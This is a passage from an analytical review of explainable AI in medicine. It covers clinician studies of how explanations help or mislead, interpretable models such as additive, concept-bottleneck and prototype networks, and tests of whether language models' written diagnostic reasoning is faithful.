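Compared with the prediction alone, written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 when it was wrong. With ten of 12 predictions correct, the average gain was 2.9 points. If the two effects stayed the same size, written reasons would improve average accuracy for any model that was right more than about 58% of the time. That threshold is low, so a study that reports only average accuracy will usually make persuasive explanations look good. But hospitals keep a clinician in charge partly to catch the model's mistakes, and written reasons made accuracy worse in those cases.

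*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI's advice was correct, which it was in 73% of cases, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. The formula above gives an average gain of 3.3 points. An undated draft of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives 4.3 and 4.6 points for the same number of students and decisions. The exact sizes of the effects are therefore uncertain, but their direction is the same in both versions.

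In the draft's experiment, each student estimated the probabilities of possible diagnoses in 15 real cases before and after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4, and earned more money for accurate estimates. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice included an explanation. Students who received explanations behaved as if the model were 15.2 points more accurate than it was. Wrong advice most hurt competent students who were appropriately unsure of their own diagnosis. They lost 12.4 points, while overconfident novices gained 9.9 points overall.

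Explanations might also harm decisions without improving them. In a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*).

### When the explanation is wrong

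An AI model can give a good explanation for a wrong diagnosis or a bad explanation for a correct one. For example, a written explanation might correctly describe an enlarged heart on an X-ray and then wrongly conclude that the patient has pneumonia. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) studied these combinations with 85 doctors and medical students. Each read 80 chest X-rays, some with written explanations, some with visual explanations, some with both, and some with neither.

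Explanations improved performance when their quality matched that of the advice. Participants did worse when correct advice came with an explanation containing many errors, and correct explanations misled them into agreeing with wrong advice. Written explanations also led to over-reliance. Even someone who is good at judging whether an explanation is medically correct therefore cannot safely rely on that to judge the diagnosis.

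He and colleagues changed the explanation without changing the recommended dose. The normal explanations listed the ten items that had most influenced the dose, such as earlier blood glucose values and insulin injections. For ten cases, the researchers randomly shuffled these items and their contributions. Experts then checked that the result didn't describe a rare but real clinical situation. The clinicians did not know that these explanations were faulty.

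The faulty explanations reduced the system's benefit and in some cases turned it into harm, especially for junior doctors. The benefit score combines the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence, so part of the drop may have come from doctors feeling less sure of a good dose, which would be reasonable when the explanation makes no sense. Still, the experiment shows that clinicians respond to the content of an explanation, not just to its presence.

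He and colleagues produced the study's normal explanations with a relative of SHAP that also credits pairs of inputs, then added constraints to make them agree with medical knowledge. One constraint reduces the weight given to missing records. Another favours the blood glucose readings that doctors consider most relevant to each injection, and it raised their share from 30.9% to 65.4% in the main data set. Experts found the revised explanations more correct, but the constraints did not change the insulin model. If the model relied on missing records, the first constraint would hide this from the doctor. The study therefore compared plausible explanations with implausible ones and did not test the effect of faithfulness.

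### Are experienced doctors harder to mislead?

The second experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that they are. In it, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin photographs. Without help, their first answer was right in 11.5% of cases. With the model's help, this rose by 21.5 percentage points. When the model was wrong, its help barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw.

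*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, MIT News) reports that the physicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, written reasons helped them 8.1 points less than the prediction alone, but the difference is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points less to 4.4 points more), so the experiment doesn't show that explanations made physicians less accurate. With written reasons, the physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better than it did without help.

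Wrong predictions may have done so little damage for a simpler reason. The physicians got only about one answer in nine right, so their accuracy had much less room to fall than that of the lay people, who started at 69.7% on an easier task. Xu and colleagues recognised this problem and also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They classed participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the model was right, and found more such participants among the students.

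But this measure also depends on how hard the task is. A physician who ignored the model and got 11.5% of answers right would still miss both of two cases the model had predicted wrongly about 78% of the time, and could easily count as deferential. The comparison with students supports the idea that expertise protects doctors, but not strongly.

The physicians' larger problem may have been that they relied on the model too little. Its predictions were right in about 79% of cases, while the physicians' first answers, even with its help, were right in only about a third. Their three answers included the right diagnosis in about 60% of cases.

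Some participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, and others saw the model's first. Among physicians who received written reasons, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the model came first, although accuracy at the end of the experiment was about the same in either order. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the explanation as evidence. If so, showing doctors the explanation before they have formed an opinion would remove some of the protection that expertise provides.

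Evidence from other specialties is less reassuring. In an experiment cited by Ud Din and colleagues, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. They left it out of their main analysis because the explanations were designed by hand. In an eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the model's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

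### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The most favourable result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of experience each diagnosed 20 difficult cases from a medical journal's image quiz, based on a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. They worked either alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. The last column of the table shows how often they followed the advice when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

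| Advice | Model's own accuracy | Gain over unaided radiologists | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasons was statistically significant. It was 7.2 points larger than the gain from the diagnosis alone, and this difference was also significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

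The last column supports this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. The two groups also followed correct advice at nearly the same rate (90.8% and 90.1% when the explanation was also correct).

A better explanation for part of the gain is that the model was more accurate. Asking a language model to reason step by step often improves its answers, and here it was right in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. If radiologists follow the advice, one more correct case can raise their accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step reasons still had a significant advantage. When they kept only cases in which all three versions were equally correct or incorrect,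 accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, which was not a significant difference. The second check is more direct but excludes the cases in which the advice could have made the most difference.

On these results, the step-by-step format is the better choice for a hospital choosing between the two, even if the written steps don't show how the model reached its answer. The list of five did poorly even though comparing alternatives is standard clinical practice. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list may lead doctors to think it covers every possibility, so they stop looking for others.

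### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance is easy to define when a model's answer is either right or wrong, but harder for an estimate such as fetal age, which is nearly always slightly off. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compare the model's estimate with the clinician's first estimate. A clinician "relies" on the model if their final estimate is closer to the model's than their first estimate was.

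| | Model closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate | Model no closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician moves towards the model | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Clinician does not | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old and a sonographer first estimates 27. If the model's estimate is 29 and the sonographer changes theirs to 28, this is appropriate reliance. If the model's estimate is 22 and the sonographer changes theirs to 25, this is over-reliance.

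Reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images with the prediction alone and 69.2% with the explanation, not a significant change. The strength of the reliance hardly changed either. Nicolson and colleagues measured it by the weight of advice,

(first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

which is 0 if the clinician ignores the model and 1 if the clinician adopts its estimate. The average was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them.

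A single rate of appropriate reliance can be misleading. If a model is better than the clinician in 90% of cases, a clinician who follows it blindly scores 90%. The fetal age model's average error was 9.4 days, much lower than the clinicians' error even with its help, so they would have done better by deferring to it more. Studies need to report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, as Nicolson and colleagues do. With explanations, the clinicians ignored the model when it was better significantly more often than they followed it when it was worse.

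The averages also hid large differences between clinicians. With explanations, six of the ten became more accurate, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, but the clinicians who afterwards judged the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved. This contrasts with the ophthalmologists who overestimated their understanding, though ten people are too few for a firm conclusion. A hospital could still test the tool with its own staff, with and without explanations, and let those who do worse with explanations turn them off.

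### The wider evidence from medical imaging

The 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed had a median of ten clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because they automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk. (Their three risk categories add up to 52 studies, so at least one count is slightly off.) For each outcome, the table covers the studies that measured it explicitly.

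| Outcome | Studies | Positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians understood the explanation | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Safety when the model was wrong | 6 | 2 |

The results for usefulness are weaker than they appear because they come largely from clinicians' own ratings. A clinician can rate a heatmap as useful even if it has never changed a treatment decision. Increasing clinicians' trust is also harmful when the model's prediction is wrong.

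The figure for diagnostic decisions probably overstates the effect of explanations. Ud Din and colleagues count the neurosurgeon study as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that rise came from the prediction. The explanation added only 0.8 points. Other studies in the same row may have the same problem.

Safety has the fewest studies and the worst results. In one of the two negative studies, ten clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. This alarming result doesn't by itself show that explanations were the cause. The other, more informative study gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions and found that more detail made their diagnoses less accurate.

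Both positive studies used designs meant to make clinicians think. One gave ten clinicians evidence for and against each diagnosis. The other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases instead of marking regions on the image, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Partly because of results like these, Ud Din and colleagues see example-based and concept-based explanations as more promising than heatmaps. Their largest example-based study, with 118 participants, found that counterfactual images produced better understanding, trust and satisfaction than LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation. However, the participants were not medical experts, so the study is weak evidence for using such explanations with clinicians.

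Very few researchers have tested explanations during real patient care. Ud Din and colleagues found four such studies. In the one they describe as a real-time deployment, 45 emergency physicians saw a model's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while assessing chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Because they saw the predictions and heatmaps together, we can't tell from this result what the heatmaps contributed. Another of the four studies reported a significant improvement in diagnosis at three centres. None of the 51 studies in the review followed patients to see whether they fared better, or clinicians to see whether they learned over time when to trust the model.

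Studies of bedside AI tools address this question even less often. Of the 20 studies reviewed in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, 15 did not mention explainability, only two showed explanations to users, and none tested whether the explanations affected decisions.

### Why some explanations helped and others did not

The type of explanation does not account for the difference. Saliency maps helped radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' experiment but added little for neurosurgeons. Written reasons were associated with better diagnoses among radiologists, but not among primary care physicians. These studies also differ in the task, the skill of the participants and the accuracy of the model, so comparing their results gives only weak evidence about which type of explanation works better.

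The accuracy of the advice is a better guide to whether an explanation helps or harms. Most of the clear harm appeared when researchers deliberately included wrong predictions or misleading explanations and analysed those cases separately. Studies that used a model that was usually right and reported mainly averages tended to find a small benefit. A developer with no intent to mislead can therefore get a favourable result by testing an explanation on cases with few errors. Including enough errors to measure their effect, and reporting that effect separately, would prevent this.

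Having clinicians do some of the reasoning themselves, by giving their own diagnosis first or weighing evidence on both sides, may also help. The support for this is weak. It comes from two small studies and from the experiments on skin photographs, in which giving the diagnosis first did not change final accuracy. But such designs at least address the known problem that people accept persuasive explanations without checking them.

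Hardly any of this research measured whether the explanations were faithful. Ud Din and colleagues did not include faithfulness among the six outcomes they recorded. In the dermatology experiments, one network made the diagnosis and a separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the reasons for it. Those reasons could describe the photograph correctly, but they could match what the network relied on only by coincidence. Dermatologists rated how accurate and informative the reasons were, which tests plausibility. Jabbour and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness, because they had trained their biased model on age and knew what its heatmaps should show. Nicolson and colleagues used a model with built-in explanations and reported that the four image parts they displayed covered 80% of its reasoning on average.

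This makes the results hard to interpret, whether or not the explanations helped. If an explanation didn't help, clinicians may have been unable to use accurate information about the model, or they may never have received any. One that did help may have worked as Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights would, without describing the model's reasoning. Researchers could separate these possibilities by showing two groups of clinicians the same predictions with equally plausible explanations, where only one group's explanations had passed a test such as deletion or weight randomisation. None of the experiments described here made that comparison.

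## Do models built to be interpretable avoid the trade-offs?

An interpretable model doesn't need a separate explanation method, which could misrepresent it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that medicine should therefore build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones.

### The case against post-hoc explanation

Rudin's central claim is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model for every patient, nobody would need the original model. If it matches for 90% of patients, a doctor can't tell whether a particular patient is in the 10% it gets wrong.

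Even an explanation that reproduces nearly every output of a model can be false. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone released from jail will be arrested again. Both inputs are correlated with race, so a second model that uses race could imitate the first one well. Using the second model as an explanation would attribute predictions to race, which was not an input to the original model.

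A feature attribution can be correct without copying the model, so the claim that every explanation must be wrong is too strong for attributions. For the hospital score, SHAP's (2, 1, 0) correctly compares one patient with a baseline. But such a comparison often leaves out what the user wants to know. Rudin shows nearly identical saliency maps of one photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps show which part of the picture mattered, but not why the network preferred one label to the other.

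In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also distrust current explanation methods for decisions about individual patients. They want developers instead to validate models rigorously, on their own data and on data from elsewhere, and they advise against requiring explainability. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* adds that many medical devices cleared by the FDA use black-box models, so requiring explanations would in practice mean requiring post-hoc ones. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats interpretability by design and reliabilism, which bases trust on tested performance, as separate alternatives to post-hoc explanation.

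### What an additive model can reveal

For a patient's risk of death, an additive model computes

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Here β₀ is the same for everyone, f₁ might be the curve for age, and f₁₂ is an optional term for two inputs that act together. A contribution of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The contributions shown for a patient are exactly the numbers the model adds up, so the explanation is faithful by construction.

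In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients could safely stay out of hospital. One of their methods learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But using the rule to keep these patients at home would have deprived them of the care that made their risk low. The team rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks, because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind they had learned.

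In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted an additive model to data on 14,199 patients from that study. The term for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the earlier team had not recognised as a problem. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can set such a term to zero or redraw it without changing the rest of the model.

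Testing the model's accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because asthma did predict survival in those hospitals. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Its explanation is equally faithful in both uses, so only someone who knows what the model is for can recognize the danger.

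A SHAP plot of the neural network might have shown the same pattern. Rudin concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed that another network recognised the word "portable" on chest X-rays, which indicates the type of X-ray machine. The additive model has a clearer advantage in being easier to repair, but repairs have limits too. If developers remove asthma as an input and retrain the model, correlated inputs such as wheezing can take over part of its effect. The data also can't show how much asthma should raise the risk, because few patients with asthma went without intensive treatment.

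### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named findings and then computes the diagnosis from them. Parveen and Zia (2026), in *Certified, Not Explained*, built several for lung nodules on CT scans. Each network rates six properties that radiologists also rate, such as spiculation (spikes radiating from the edge), and a logistic regression turns the ratings into a probability of malignancy. A radiologist who disagrees with a rating can change it and get a new probability. When Parveen and Zia replaced five of the six ratings in their main model with radiologists' ratings, its average area under the ROC curve (AUC) rose from about 0.84 to 0.89.

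The second step is as easy to follow as a points score, but the ratings come from an ordinary neural network. A rating called "spiculation" can therefore carry information about something else, a problem known as leakage. Suppose two nodules have equally spiky edges, but one scan comes from a hospital that mainly treats cancer. If the network rates spiculation 0.9 for that nodule and 0.7 for the other, its diagnoses may improve, but its explanation is now false. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage as

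I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true finding, Ĉ the network's rating, Y the diagnosis, and I the amount of information that one gives about the other. A rating can also leak information about other findings.

Leakage does not directly affect a model's performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) explains, so it is hard to notice. It may become visible only when someone corrects a rating. The correction replaces the hidden information with the true finding, and according to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), this can make the model less accurate.

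In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigated how much accuracy the concepts themselves can support, using photographs of 200 bird species annotated for 112 features, such as beak shape. A classifier given only the human annotations of each photograph identified the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while two standard concept models reached 73% and 77%. The annotations contain errors, so 37.5% isn't a strict upper limit, but the gap is large.

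Those two models' training labels help explain this. They assign the same features to every photograph of a species, even if the tail or the legs are out of view. Human annotations of individual photographs agree with these labels only 82% of the time, yet the models matched the labels about 95% of the time. To do so, a model has to infer features it can't see from clues to the species, whereas a concept bottleneck is supposed to infer the species from the features. A medical model could do the same if its developers derived the labels for each finding from the final diagnosis.

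Saralajew and colleagues then blurred the body part each concept refers to. In one of the two models, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Monitoring the scores would hardly have revealed that the evidence was missing. When a related model was restricted to small patches of the image, the accuracy achievable from its concept scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the accuracy achievable from human annotations. Even then, the model often used the head to score concepts about the body, wings and tail.

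A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four kinds of concept model. One had a leakage score of only 0.0017, against 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck, because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

The evidence on leakage from lung nodules is more encouraging. In Parveen and Zia's main model, the features used to rate one finding revealed about as much about the other findings as the correlations between the radiologists' ratings would predict. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports that penalizing leakage during training drastically reduces it. But in one of Parveen and Zia's five test groups, the network's ratings predicted malignancy better than the radiologists' own ratings did. Parveen and Zia suggest leakage or unusual ratings in that group as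 possible causes.

### Prototypes that look similar only to the network

A prototype network compares parts of an image with stored examples. As Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, describe the original version, ProtoPNet, a convolutional network turns the image into a grid of vectors. Each prototype is the vector of a patch from a training image. The network looks for the best match to each prototype and adds up the results:

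score for a diagnosis = Σₖ wₖ × (highest similarity between prototype k and any cell of the grid)

The user sees the matching patches side by side, with their similarity and weight. The weighted sum of similarities is faithful, but the network measures similarity between two internal vectors, which may not match what a person would call similar. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that classifies bird species with 85% accuracy by comparing them with pictures of cars. Even when two patches look alike, the explanation may not show whether colour, texture or shape produced the match (*Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, 2024).

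Other prototype networks have done better. In a user study in *Tell me why* (2025), on average 86% of the images that activated a prototype belonged to one recognisable category, such as "breast" for birds. Elhadri and colleagues show a fracture-detection network whose prototypes correspond to recognised fracture types. But they also report that prototype networks for medical images often learn irrelevant prototypes and highlight areas that don't line up with the matching part of the image.

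Prototypes can also help developers find shortcuts that a model has learned. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) added misleading patches to bird photographs and then inspected the trained network. Of its 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly showed only the patches, and users could be asked to remove those prototypes. However, few hospitals would have time to inspect that many prototypes for every model.

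### Attention and built-in gates

Developers often present a map of an image network's attention weights as an explanation. Pesapane and colleagues found that mammography studies frequently do this without testing whether the map is faithful.

In their main lung nodule model, Parveen and Zia tested a related component, a gate that closes about two thirds of the image patches. As long as the gate stays fixed, the content of a closed patch cannot affect the output, which is a stronger guarantee than most explanations offer. When they replaced closed patches with noise, the output did not change at all in any of the 15 trained models.

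But the gate shows very little about why the model classifies a nodule as malignant. Parveen and Zia trained another version on shuffled labels, so its predictions could be no better than chance. Its gate maps were as similar to the real model's (0.993) as the maps of two properly trained models were to each other (0.992). Both versions had received outlines of the nodules during training and their gates had learned to find the nodule, so a radiologist would probably find either map convincing.

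The gate also ranked the patches less well than some post-hoc methods did. In a deletion test where higher scores are better, the gate scored 0.905, an attention map calculated afterwards from the same network scored 0.937, and a random order scored 0.655. The test may favour some of the post-hoc methods, but its results don't support the idea that built-in explanations are automatically more faithful.

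### Stability and usefulness

Interpretable models are no more stable under retraining than other models. The three kidney models that divided credit differently between creatinine and cystatin C were all additive, and the impossibility theorem for correlated inputs applies to them too. Caruana and colleagues average each curve over many versions of the model trained on resampled data, which makes the curve steadier and provides error bars.

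Their second model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. For one high-risk patient, the four largest contributions all came from counts of earlier hospital stays:

| Input | Patient's value | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Stays ever | 40 | 0.314 |
| Stays in the last 12 months | 19 | 0.302 |
| Stays in the last 6 months | 10 | 0.278 |
| Stays in the last 3 months | 4 | 0.214 |

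Together, the rows triple the odds of readmission. But a hospital stay last month counts in every row, so retraining could shift credit between rows while hardly changing the prediction. This makes the total more reliable than any single row.

A doctor also can't change how often a patient was in hospital last year, so the explanation is faithful and easy to understand but doesn't suggest a treatment. Other parts of an additive model may reflect how hospitals keep records. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients have a recorded heart rate of 0, which means it was normal or nobody measured it. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, so in practice a doctor would see only a short extract, much as with a post-hoc explanation.

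In the lung nodule model, the maps for individual findings were unstable too. After Parveen and Zia subtracted the part that the maps for all six findings shared, the maps from two training runs had an average correlation of only 0.078. A map that seems to show where the model found spiculation could look very different after retraining.

### Is there a cost in accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, especially on tabular data with meaningful measurements. Caruana and colleagues' results support this. The table gives the AUC for both of their prediction tasks.

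| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs of inputs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate for pneumonia and about as accurate as boosted trees for readmission. The neural network from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so its accuracy was roughly the same as the best additive model's. However, these results are from 2015 and can't show how additive models compare with the best current methods for clinical tables.

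Simpler models may lose a little more accuracy. When Caruana and colleagues replaced continuous measurements with ranges chosen by medical experts, as points scores usually do, the AUC of their additive model for pneumonia fell by about 0.01. But a readable model can also help people improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the models and correcting the data improved it significantly.

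For images, the cost depends heavily on the network. Parveen and Zia trained three kinds on 764 lung nodules, with and without a concept bottleneck:

| Network | AUC without bottleneck | AUC with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.908 | 0.845 |
| Vision transformer | 0.876 | 0.873 |
| Mamba (processes patches in sequence) | 0.869 | 0.843 |

The bottleneck barely lowered the vision transformer's performance, but that comparison understates the loss because the best unrestricted model was the convolutional network. The best bottleneck model scored 0.035 lower than that network. Some of this loss may come from the choice of findings, since the six ratings leave out calcification, which radiologists also assess. The malignancy labels also came from radiologists' opinions, so the figures don't measure how many cancers either model would miss.

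A concept model can match a black box because its concepts are sufficient or because its scores leak extra information, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which. The bird model that lost 29 percentage points of accuracy when restricted to small patches suggests that requiring faithful concepts can reduce accuracy much more than reported.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. On the figures above, this rule would have favoured the additive model for pneumonia but allowed the convolutional network for lung nodules. Rudin's weaker proposal is to require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would at least give hospitals the figures to judge the trade-off.

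### The defence of post-hoc explanations

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still be useful. It cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which saliency maps made radiologists more accurate, and another in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its inputs changed. The paper calls this ability functional understanding. It adds that doctors already rely on explanations from human experts, which often don't match how the experts reached their judgements.

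This disagreement is partly about what faithfulness requires. People who can use an explanation to predict how a model will respond have learned something true about the model, so the explanation must be faithful to its behaviour. Rudin also wants the explanation to name the inputs the model uses. An explanation that names one kidney marker when the model uses another would still let a doctor predict most scores, but it would mislead the doctor when a laboratory error affects only one marker.

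Hatherley and colleagues describe a similar problem in a note. A manager rejects a proposal out of worry about their own role, but cites a real lack of money. The stated reason is a good justification but a poor guide to what would change the decision, because the manager would still reject the proposal if money became available. Similarly, an unfaithful explanation can help a doctor justify a decision without showing what would change the model's output.

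The two sides also judge success differently. Hatherley and colleagues emphasise clinicians' accuracy when they work with the model, while Rudin worries about wrong explanations that nobody can detect. The experiments with clinicians give each side some support, since explanations often raised average accuracy slightly but could also make wrong advice more persuasive. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that doctors make their own judgement first to reduce that risk.

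It is also unclear whether interpretable models would help doctors more. Some clinicians have preferred concept-based explanations to heatmaps, but that doesn't show that these explanations improve their decisions. Pesapane and colleagues reviewed 14 mammography studies, six of which used models interpretable by design. None of the 14 tested whether the explanations helped radiologists.

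## Can a language model's written reasons for a diagnosis be trusted?

A language model can write its own explanation of a diagnosis, without a separate explanation method or a readable structure. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from those most likely to come next. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that asking a model to explain itself therefore cannot guarantee the true reason for its answer. Medical textbooks and case reports contain good reasons for almost every diagnosis, so a model that has learned from them can write medically correct reasons even when those reasons did not lead to its answer. A fluent, medically correct explanation is thus even weaker evidence of faithfulness than a well-placed heatmap.

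Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation anyway. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 42 recent medical AI papers that used written reasoning, 16 also considered it a way to make the model interpretable.

How much a written explanation can reveal depends on when the model writes it and what information it draws on. Reasoning written before the answer, called chain of thought, can influence the answer because each word becomes part of the input for the next, but the answer may not depend on it. A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it, but might still correctly describe the basis for it. In other systems, a different model makes the prediction, a method such as SHAP estimates how much each input contributed, and a language model puts these attributions into words. Readers can then check the text against the attributions,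 but if the attributions are unfaithful to the model that made the prediction, the explanation is unfaithful too, even when the text describes them accurately.

Grading a model's written reasons for completeness and correctness doesn't test whether they are faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model can meet both standards even if its stated reasoning did not cause its answer. To test faithfulness, testers have to change something and observe what happens.

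### Removing a cited finding

Suppose a model diagnoses sepsis and cites fever, low blood pressure and raised lactate. A tester can apply the earlier comprehensiveness test to one cited finding at a time, for example by deleting the lactate result from the case and asking again. This version shares the earlier test's weakness, because the diagnosis may stay the same even if the model used the lactate result, when fever and low blood pressure are enough. The test therefore shows only whether a finding was necessary.

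*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) applied this test to six models, using 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model wrote its reasoning, listed the key clinical concepts and chose an answer. The researchers then removed the listed concepts from the question one at a time. They also asked each question ten times to see how much the answer, the reasoning and the list varied.

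| Model | Correct answers | Consistency of answers | Similarity of reasoning text | Overlap of cited concepts | Cited concepts whose removal changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 72% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 23% |
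| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 28% |

Bolla and colleagues report that 23.3% of all cited concepts were necessary for the answer, although the six figures in the table average 25%. The share was 19.2% for the 156 cited symptoms and 31.8% for the 170 cited anatomical terms.

MiniMax comes closest to a stable and plausible explanation that is not faithful. It was usually right, gave consistent answers and wrote similar reasoning each time, yet removing a cited concept rarely mattered. However, only the wording was stable. The lists of concepts from two runs of the same model barely overlapped, so a doctor who asked twice would get similar-sounding text that cited different evidence. (Some of this may be synonyms that the measure counted as different concepts.)

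Agreement between models was also a poor guide to whether their reasons could be trusted. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time on average, but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. So a second model's agreement may support a diagnosis but not the reasons given for it.

Bolla and colleagues also found that the cited concepts mattered less when the answer was correct (21% compared with 40%) and when the model answered more consistently (a rank correlation of −0.47). They call the first result a "correctness paradox", but chance alone could produce both results. The study had no control in which the same question was asked again with nothing removed. If a model gives one answer in seven runs out of ten and another in the remaining three, two runs would disagree 42% of the time by chance, and the test would count those changes as evidence of faithfulness. Models are probably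 less consistent on questions they get wrong, so more of their answers to those questions would change by chance.

The paper's worked example suggests that this happened. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts in explaining its answer about a newborn with a heart defect, and the test counted three as necessary. Two of those three, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, do not appear in the case as printed, so there was nothing to remove. The model's answer also changed after one of three harmless rewordings of the question.

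Redundant clues probably also lower the share of necessary concepts, especially in easy cases. For MiniMax, that share was 3.5% on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones. The study therefore doesn't show that accurate or consistent models are less faithful, only that their reasons still need to be tested.

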